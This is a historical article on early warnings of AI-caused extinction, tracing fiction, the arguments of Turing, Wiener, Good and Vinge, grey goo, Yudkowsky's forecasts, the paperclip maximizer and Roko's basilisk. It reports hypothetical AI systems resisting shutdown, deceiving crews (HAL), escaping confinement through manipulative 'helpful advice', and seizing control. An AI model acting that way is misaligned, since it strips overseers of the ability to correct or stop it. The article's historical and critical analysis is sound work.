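# Early public warnings of AI extinction, and how science fiction and popular framings shaped the debate

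## Machine takeover in fiction and science before 2000

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction reached the front pages in 2023. By then people had been writing for 160 years about machines that overthrow humanity. Most of the early writing was fiction, but from 1951 a few mathematicians who knew the fiction well argued in radio talks and scientific papers that something similar might really happen. Critics often say the modern warnings come from films, and judging that claim takes some knowledge of both the fiction and the scientific arguments.

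Early writers mostly had other words for the ideas defined here, or no words for them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that singles out a problem, who causes it and what to do about it. For example, "the robots are rebelling" and "the product is faulty" are different frames for the same accident.

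### The stories

The idea of artificial servants is ancient. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the golden handmaidens that the god Hephaestus forges in the *Iliad*. The idea that machines might replace humans as the ruling species is much younger. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English settler who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals ever changed, and that they were selected by their usefulness to people, as animals are by natural selection. He concluded that humanity was building its own successors.

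Butler's machines mean no harm. They feel no greed or jealousy, and they will treat us roughly as we treat horses and dogs, because they need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. They gain power because people depend on them, and every day more people spend their lives tending them. Butler presents all this in a deadpan tone, then calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

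Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and the plot that most people now associate with machine takeover. A factory sells artificial workers made of synthetic flesh, and one of its scientists makes some of them more like people. The robots come to resent their masters, lead a worldwide revolt and kill every human but one. They act out of malice, but they have a grievance. Butler's point about offspring returns as a twist, since the victors cannot reproduce and a character has burned the formula for making robots. Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar at Cambridge, reads uprising stories as being about slavery. Henrickson (2020), reviewing the essay collection *AI Narratives*, quotes her view that such a story is "not about the technology itself" and reflects much older accounts of intelligent people used as tools. Her reading fits *R.U.R.*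 very well, but it fits some of the later stories less well.

When Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1939, he was tired of robots that turn on their makers. He treated the robot instead as an engineered product with safety features, the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first spelled out in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury gets a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. Its builders have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive, so its drive to protect itself balances its drive to obey, and it runs in circles while the men who need the selenium are in danger. The robot means no harm and is following its rules exactly as written. Readers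 have sometimes taken the Laws for a real safety proposal, and Dihal told the University of Cambridge that even a US Navy report had cited them. She called them a storytelling device: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!"

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of its five crew members. The film, which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, leaves the motive fairly open. Clarke's novel of the same year explains that HAL's makers built it to report truthfully, but mission planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and this conflict causes it to make errors. When the astronauts decide to disconnect it, HAL defends itself.

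In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, filmed in 1970, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer built to prevent war. The computer finds its Soviet counterpart, links up with it, and uses the missiles to force both governments to obey. It keeps the peace, as its makers intended, but on terms they would never have accepted, and they cannot retake control because they deliberately gave up the means to do so.

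*The Terminator* (1984) also begins with a defence computer. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and started a nuclear war to get rid of them. The conflict is a struggle for control, which Skynet's side wages by extermination. Many people remember Skynet's motive as hatred, perhaps because what they see on screen is a metal skeleton with red eyes hunting a young woman. Hatred is rarer in this fiction than its reputation suggests. The purest example is Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a computer keeps five people alive to torture them.

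### The scientists

Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of the computer in the 1930s, discussed machine takeover in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He spent most of the talk on how to build a thinking machine. He proposed starting with something simple that learns from experience and having it taught by a schoolmaster who knows nothing of its inner workings but has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. At the end, he asked what would follow if this worked. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the satirical novel of 1872 into which Butler had worked his letter.

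This is Turing's whole argument, and it is thin. He gave no reason why the cleverer party must end up in charge, did not say what the machines would do with us afterwards, and did not mention extinction. He also did not think the matter urgent. The article *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and as saying it would come within the next millennium, if at all.

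Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more specific about what could go wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce results that nobody put into them. An IBM program for playing checkers (draughts), for example, adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and could beat the man who had programmed it after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener thought such a machine could be dangerous without surpassing human intelligence. It would only have to act so fast that its operators understood what it was doing too late to turn it off.

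People still cite the paper for its next point, that a machine does what we told it to do, which may differ from what we wanted. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. He also imagined a learning machine trained on war games to run a nuclear war. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that when we use a machine we cannot interrupt, we had better be sure that the "purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is very nearly the present form of the alignment problem, and it involves neither superintelligence nor ill will.

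Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, drew the opposite lesson from it. He told Gilbert Burck of *Fortune* that the program won only through perfect memory and speed. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's view that computers would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful computers, but only after people had shown them how. Samuel reasoned that people would therefore have to understand more than the machine, and would stay in charge. He allowed one exception, an artificial brain as complex as a human's that acted independently, but considered it as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

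Samuel's reply answers the concern that a machine might develop a will of its own, but it is weaker against the bottle factory example, where the machine has no will and follows its instructions exactly. His premise that builders must understand what they build is also less convincing now, because engineers train systems whose inner workings they cannot explain in any detail.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then occur. Whether this led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. This seems to be the earliest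 of the scientists' texts discussed here to name extinction outright as a possible result.

Good's famous 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than we can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

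Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine more or less implies that the machine can improve on itself. His argument does not settle how much each improvement helps with the next or how long each takes, and later writers disagree on both questions. Good wanted such a machine soon, and he mentioned the danger in a proviso. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one, and he thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

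*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, took Good's proviso as its subject. Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity because he thought every existing model of the future would fail beyond it. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

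Most of Vinge's argument about control deals with two proposed safeguards, confinement and built-in rules such as Asimov's Laws. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. As for built-in rules, he argued that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He thought a ban would fail for the same reason, since forbidding such technologies "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He considered physical extinction one possible outcome, and was not sure it was the worst.

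The prison argument shows that confinement is hard, but not that a confined machine would want to leave or would harm anyone once out. Vinge filled that gap with analogies to how people treat animals, which are little more than suggestive.

### Where the stories and the science meet

Fiction and science influenced each other. Turing cited *Erewhon*, and Wiener defended Butler against people who had dismissed him. Wiener also took his main illustrations from tales of magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener liked these stories because the magic in them carries out requests literally. Good thought it curious that writers outside science fiction so seldom made his point about control, and remarked that it is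 sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He then turned to a story about a machine that refuses to design a better machine.

Good then became involved in science fiction himself. According to *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from Virginia Tech, where he spent most of his career, he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick on the science of *2001*. Kubrick shot the film in England, so the location may be a mistake, but The Independent also records that Kubrick consulted him. Clarke named Good in the novel, in a passage quoted on the IEEE Computer Society's biographical page, *Irving John (Jack) Good*. In it, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains, which is how HAL comes to think.

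Clarke also brought Good's argument to a mass readership. His essay *The Mind of the Machine* appeared in *Playboy* in December 1968, the same year the film *2001* opened. He quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine is playing with fire, and that fire had once helped to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answered that this time "we may be the 'other animals'". He also asked what the optimum human population would be in a world run by machines, and observed that one possible answer is zero.

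Vinge both taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. According to a note to the reprint *What is the Singularity?*, his stories won Hugo Awards, the genre's best-known prize. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which explorers wake a malign superintelligence, came out the year before the essay. He also cited novelists as evidence, saying that those who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had been the first to run into "an opaque wall across the future".

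The scientists' arguments can be sound even if fiction inspired them. The strength of Good's reasoning about machines that design machines depends on its premises, wherever he first met the idea. But the critics have a point about selection. Because stories need conflict, people who draw their examples from them will find many disasters and few machines that simply work.

### Hatred and indifference

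The borrowing also caused confusion about why machines would harm people. Čapek's robots kill because they resent people, whereas Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without having any attitude towards him. The Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that began work in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this distinction under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed robots with a primate's resentment of low status as science fiction. It argued that the more plausible danger is that human survival takes scarce resources, and a machine might have other uses for them.

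Films have mostly stayed with the first kind. Henrickson describes Gabriel Recchia's study of how English-language film and television portray AI. On screen, losing control of AI means malfunctioning circuits and rebellion, whereas actual AI systems go wrong by optimising their instructions too well. For example, a system told to keep a pancake off the floor throws it as high as it can.

Warnings about a hateful machine and warnings about an indifferent one call for different answers. A critic can fairly answer the first by saying that computers have no tribal pride or lust for power unless somebody builds it in. That answer doesn't address the second, which requires only a capable system, a badly specified goal and nobody able to stop it in time. But the indifferent machine is also harder to believe in, because it has no face and no motive that an audience would recognise. Whoever warns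 of it has to show, step by step, how a mistake about bottles could kill everyone.

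## The first forecasts of extinction: nanotechnology, then AI

In 1986, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the first machine that simple arithmetic suggested could drive humans extinct without any hostility toward them. The machine had no intelligence. It appeared in his popular book on molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that would build objects by placing molecules one by one. For the next fifteen years, some of the people who thought hardest about human extinction feared nanotechnology more than AI. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning that AI will kill everyone. In the late 1990s he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible because he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone first.

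### Drexler's replicator

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, thought that once people could stack atoms, fifty years might bring more change than all the centuries since near-medieval times. A device called an assembler would do the stacking. It was a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, a tape controls where the arm puts them, and each piece bonds to the structure on contact. If the tape describes the assembler and all its supporting machinery, the assembler can build another one. Drexler called the whole system a replicator.

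*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage in which Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. He counted less than 150 million atoms in its arms, tape reader and simple computer, then assumed a billion to be safe. Fast enzymes process nearly a million molecules a second, so he assumed the machine could place a million atoms a second. At that rate, placing a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium needs to divide in good conditions.

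A single replicator working alone would build 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies build copies too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are 2^36 machines, or about 69 billion. Together they would still be nearly invisible. If each contains a billion carbon atoms, it weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and all of them together weigh about 1.4 milligrams.

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Replicators | Combined mass |
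|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3.5 × 10^41 | slightly more than the Earth |

This agrees with Drexler, who wrote that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. The exact speed hardly matters, because machines ten times slower would still reach the Earth's mass in 16 days.

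The supply of parts and energy does matter, and the calculation treats it as unlimited. Bacteria divide about as fast as Drexler's machines, but their growth stops when they run out of food. Drexler knew this, and remarked that the bottle of prepared chemicals in which his replicator floats would run dry long before the numbers became astronomical. Freitas and Merkle also reprint a later description, which again puts the machines in a special chemical bath.

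The doubling would be dangerous only if the replicators could live on what they found outdoors, a separate claim that Drexler made in a later chapter. He imagined artificial "plants" with solar cells crowding out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, drift like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People in his circle already called this the grey goo problem. He thought careful design could prevent such an accident, and he worried at least as much about what governments would deliberately do with the technology.

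The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later tried to remove another obstacle, the time the goo would need to travel. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes an attack in which nanobots first spend several weeks spreading thinly through all living matter, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Then they all start copying themselves where they are. Fifty doublings multiply each one about a thousand trillionfold, which Kurzweil estimated would take about 90 minutes, or 108 seconds per doubling, some nine times faster than Drexler's machine. He used this scenario to argue for having a nanotechnological "immune system" in place beforehand. He still assumed that a machine could feed on any living thing, which is the assumption chemists attacked.

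### Grey goo becomes news

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation at a conference, where Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered sentient robots science fiction, but Kurzweil, whose inventions he admired, was telling him that they might arrive soon.

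Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can keep spreading after whoever released it has lost control. He also thought these technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, because a small group with the right knowledge might be able to develop them. He quoted Drexler on grey goo and concluded that humanity should give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

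Joy was not the first to make any of these arguments, but he had helped build the industry he was warning about, which gave the essay much of its force. Newspapers covered it widely.

Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* followed in 2002. In it, a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny machines, which reproduce, learn and begin to hunt the people who made them. By making the machines predators, Crichton returned to a more dramatic kind of story than Drexler's grey goo, which would dissolve people as indifferently as hedges.

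In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots devour the planet, and had asked scientists to discuss the dangers of nanotechnology. The following year he wrote that he had never used the term and did not believe this would happen, but by then the headline was far better known than the questions he had raised.

Governments, meanwhile, were spending heavily on different research that was also called nanotechnology. In an updated edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalled that the field grew explosively, partly because researchers relabelled existing work, and that the United States launched its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001. Critics responded with talk of Pandora's box. The public therefore heard about self-copying robots and about new coatings and materials at the same time, under the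 same name.

### A race between superweapons and superintelligence

Readers of the Extropians mailing list had been arguing about this for years. The Extropians were a mostly Californian circle who hoped to live forever, expand into space and, in many cases, upload their minds into computers. *The Tomorrow People*, an *Observer* cover story (McClellan, 1995), introduced them to British readers as a boundlessly optimistic cult of libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

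In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996), then a teenager, announced a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which offered reaching the Singularity as fast as possible as an "Interim Meaning Of Life". He had taken the term from Vinge, but Vinge had treated the Singularity mainly as a danger.

The essay's opening argument, as the blogger Papworth quoted it, starts from computers that double in speed every two years. Once AIs do the research, each doubling takes two years of their time, which passes sooner for us as they get faster. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computing speed becomes infinite after four years in total. Yudkowsky put the date at 2021 and said he would like to do it sooner. *Nanotechnology*, a message from the same month, calculated a date of about 2025, using eighteen-month doublings and a human brain 100,000 times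 faster than the computers of the day.

The arithmetic is neat but has a major flaw, because it assumes that thinking speed is the only limit on building better computers. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for people to build chip factories.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a more careful version in *Singularity Analysis*, replying to the philosopher Max More. More, a leading Extropian, accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would leap from there to superintelligence. Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite itself. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently its code uses that power. A gain in intelligence lets it improve the code, which makes it more intelligent again. To simplify a little, if each gain produces another half as large, the gains add up to only twice the original one,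 and the AI stalls. If each gain produces another at least as large, the process keeps going. Yudkowsky called the point where this begins the Transcend Point.

Good had left open how much each improvement would help with the next, and this shows what the answer depends on without supplying it. Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would stall before it reached human level, at the stage of understanding its own design, and then suddenly surpass us. He conceded that More might be right, because human intelligence could sit at some natural bottleneck, but he thought ten years was the longest an AI could stay stuck there. People later used the terms "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" for a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or months.

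Yudkowsky's early warning of extinction was urgent because he expected nanotechnology to arrive soon. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes at length from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised at about twenty. Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler expected nanotechnology around 2013, and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". He thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He also thought civilisation would keep changing until it either created a superintelligence or wiped itself out, and he expected one of these to happen soon.

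Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, worried much less about an accidental grey goo outbreak than about a war fought with nanotechnology, which he called far more likely and far more deadly. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that helped to explain why the Cold War never became open war, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to race to build nanoweapons, then use them at once for blackmail or attack. He admitted that he could not work out the stages by which this would happen, or even how he himself would react. This is weak support for calling the outcome a virtual certainty, though others on the list shared the worry.

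In the same document, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened: nanotechnology at even odds by about 2010, smarter-than-human AI in 2020, and uploading in 2040. On these estimates, the most dangerous technology would come first. He saw no hope of speeding up uploading by thirty years, but he thought programmers could start work on AI immediately with ordinary computers, so he set a target for AI of 2010, and preferably 2005. He concluded that humanity had to create an AI to win, and had to "outrace nanotechnology" to avoid losing.

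He had fallback plans in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. They included self-sustaining space stations, so that somebody would survive, and a crude AI designed in advance to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Another plan was to preserve knowledge of AI in Australia through a nuclear war.

Joy's essay came out within months of this plan. He and Yudkowsky agreed that nanotechnology could end the human race, but Joy wanted people to stop developing it. Yudkowsky's rule for large groups was to assume that at least one person will do the thing you are afraid of, which makes a voluntary halt useless. In a message of October 1999, he wrote that going slowly when you should have hurried would be far worse than the reverse mistake. He also wanted his allies to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed.

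### The origin of the 70% forecast

Later writers often report that Yudkowsky gave a 70% chance of human extinction from nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015. The figure goes back to a message in which he wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The message survives in a reply of 25 March 1999, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). Yudkowsky's most realistic estimate was 2020 for a self-improving AI and before 2015 for nanowar. On his most optimistic estimate, his own AI project might succeed in 2006, while nanowar could come as early as 2003. Another list member, Burkhead (1999), copied out the same dates four days later, so there is little doubt about the wording.

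The popular version reconstructs his forecast, getting the 70% by subtracting his 30% from a hundred. Because he added "probably less" to the 30%, the 70% is a minimum. He gave 2003 as the earliest date for a nanowar and 2015 as the most realistic one, but he did not attach the percentage to the period between them. He also did not say in the passage what would count as not "making it". In the later plan he defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, and counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

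Still, the reconstruction is reasonably fair, because he was plainly saying that humanity would probably not survive and that nanotechnology was the most likely reason. More precisely, in March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and expected a nanowar before 2015.

### Building the rescue, then fearing it

The plan called for a nonprofit to fund the work on a tiny budget. Yudkowsky's best guess was that the nonprofit could start with $100,000 but should have $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years. The money would pay for two programmers, one working on a new programming language called Flare and the other, Yudkowsky himself, on the AI. He was extremely reluctant to act as founder and hoped someone with more charisma would come forward.

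In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute anyway, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the early money. The institute soon dropped his idea of a worldwide open-source AI industry in favour of a small private team. Garfinkel quotes its forecast that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute called this a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute, and the plan supports this.

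Several people on the list had already seen the problem with this rescue. A member who signed himself den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order, because nanoweapons were fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a superintelligence would be beyond anyone's control. In July 1999 he wrote that building one and hoping it would be kind "instead of using our atoms for something more useful" was reckless to the point of suicidal. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to *slow down* the Singularity.

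He had two reasons for not being more afraid. The first was the race itself. If humanity is probably going to die in a nanowar, an AI that might be friendly is a better bet than no AI, though he told the list in March 1999 that he could not be certain how friendly it would be. Second, he thought that if some things really are right and others wrong, a superintelligence would work out which and act accordingly, and that if nothing is right or wrong, a world where the AI kills everyone is no worse than this one. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave moderate probability to a superintelligence that becomes certain all goals are worthless and stops acting.

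The argument is chilling because it makes human survival a side issue, and he was not alone in entertaining it. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message to the list, asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater".

The argument fails if a mind can know what people consider right and still not care. Yudkowsky came to accept this over the next few years. He later said that he began working out how to give an AI good goals only as a precaution, in case goodness did not come automatically with intelligence, and then found that this was the main problem. At the end of 2004, he wrote that he had been badly mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

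Yudkowsky explains the replacement view on his website with an example about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can see that taking it would lead him to kill. Yudkowsky reasons that a mind able to rewrite itself will likewise tend to protect its original goals, whatever they are. A superintelligence with bad goals would therefore keep them, and the first machine to improve itself might permanently determine the future.

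This reversed the strategy of 1999 but kept most of its premises. Yudkowsky still expected a self-improving AI to surpass humans quickly and nanotechnology to be enormously powerful, though now mainly as a tool for such an AI. But he now thought friendliness was difficult to achieve, which made it dangerous to rush to build the AI. The institute turned from building AI quickly to working out how to build it safely, and in 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky warned that an AI could have other uses for the atoms people are made of, the point den Otter had made against him in 1999.

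Yudkowsky has disowned his early work, but his notices give different cutoff dates. In one, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. In another, he sets the cutoff at 2001 and asks readers to treat anything older as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. People still argue over whether these forecasts should count against his later ones, given that he has disowned them.

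### Warwick and de Garis

In the same years, two academics forecast machine dominance without relying on nanotechnology or an intelligence explosion. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in 1997. He argued that humans rule the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, and that machines will become more intelligent than humans and will then rule. The book opens in an imagined 2050 in which machines keep people much as people keep livestock.

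This repeats Turing's argument of 1951 but adds a date, and it has much the same gap. Warwick's proposed answer was more original. He thought that if machines were going to overtake people, people should become partly machine. In 1998 he had a surgeon put a chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights in his department, and in 2002 he had an array of electrodes connected to a nerve.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher, tried to build artificial brains from circuits that evolved inside computer hardware, first in Kyoto and then in Brussels. He expected that machines would become trillions of times more capable than people later in the twenty-first century, and called them "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build them. The split would be between "Cosmists", who would see artilects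 as humanity's highest purpose, and "Terrans", who would see an intolerable risk of extermination. Each side would be willing to kill to prevent the other's victory. De Garis expected billions of deaths, most of them before any artilect existed. He considered himself a Cosmist and continued his research.

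## How the warnings reached the mass media, 2003–2022

Until 2014, few newspaper readers had encountered the argument that a superintelligence might destroy humanity through indifference. It was known mainly to the Extropians and their successors, a handful of philosophers, and the Singularity Institute's donors. Two thought experiments, one about paperclips and the other about torture, became famous before the argument did, in versions that left out most of the reasoning.

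### Paperclips and the basilisk

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, had joined the Extropians' discussions in 1996. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips to make two points. The first is that a very intelligent mind need not want roughly what people want, such as freedom or status, though people tend to assume it would. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that is happy to serve, or in one whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and which fights every attempt to change that goal. The second is that good intentions are not enough, because a well-meaning team could make a big mistake in designing the goal, and the machine might then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

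The danger comes from the words "as many as possible". A machine with that goal never has enough paperclips, so it always has a use for more metal, energy and land, including whatever people need to stay alive. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove the danger, because the machine would protect its goal for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the pill. The encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir no emotions.

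Much of this got lost as the example spread. Some people took it as a prediction about office supplies, others as a story about a machine too stupid to see what its owner meant. Bostrom's 2003 paper has no owner and no order, though his later book does put the AI in charge of a factory. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. The player starts by selling paperclips one at a time and ends by consuming the universe. The game conveys the idea of a limitless goal rather well, because the player also just wants to make the number of paperclips go up. The press was more hesitant. The headline of *Frankenstein's paperclips*, a press article reposted by Innovation Toronto, ties the example to the kind of story Bostrom was trying to get away from. The article explains the point about motives correctly, but only after calling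 the scenario "apparently silly".

Hardly anyone repeated the conclusion of Bostrom's paper, that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from a war fought with nanotechnology. In 1999, Yudkowsky had given the same reason for hurrying.

The second thought experiment did the circle more damage. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. It involves a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI that will do enormous good, and more good the sooner it exists. If people today expect the AI to punish everyone who knew of the idea and failed to help, they have a motive to help. According to the argument, this gives the AI an incentive to be the kind of machine that tortures those who don't. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains that people named the argument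 after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because anyone who reads the argument joins the group at risk.

The argument is weak, and other LessWrong users said so at once. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't change whether they helped, so it would have no real reason to carry out the threat. But Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said that he had never thought the argument correct, but had been angry that Roko would publish an idea he believed was dangerous. To outsiders, the ban looked like proof that the group was frightened.

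In July 2014 *Slate* ran an article on the Roko's basilisk affair headed "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It described futurists as "freaked out" without establishing how many of them believed any of it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article that lists the *Slate* piece, treats the basilisk as a kind of implicit religion. Other sites then reported that people used the basilisk to extract donations for AI research, although Roko had offered it as a reason never to build that kind of AI. The basilisk returned to the press in 2018, after Elon Musk and the musician Grimes reportedly met over a pun on its name. The Conversation published *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, and many similar pieces appeared.

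The basilisk gave journalists an easy way to portray people who warned that AI could cause human extinction as a sect with a forbidden text, though it has no bearing on whether those people were right.

### A bestseller and two famous voices

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the same summer as the *Slate* article and had the opposite effect. According to Khatchadourian's (2015) long *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, the book began as one chapter of a work on existential risks, alongside chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The other chapters came to seem less compelling while the AI chapter kept growing, until Bostrom pasted it into a new file. He too had moved from fearing nanotechnology most to fearing AI most. He was also no longer in a hurry, and now worried that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than learning to build one.

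The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to protect them. Finding an owl egg seems so hard that they put off studying how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom argues that almost any goal, even winning a game, gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources, invent technology and prevent people from turning it off. He calls these instrumental goals because the machine pursues them as a means to something else. He offers little evidence that such a machine was close, and he admits that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", adding in an endnote that he does not know which ones.

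Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in the United States. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to apply the methods of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic life. Bostrom told him that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied the subject. Bostrom disliked science fiction, although his institute had a poster of HAL 9000 and a black logo that he compared to the monolith in *2001*.

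The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer, prompted the next warning. It opened in April 2014, and on 1 May The Independent printed *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an opinion piece by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The piece began with the film and said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". The headline opened with Hawking's name and did not mention Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI.

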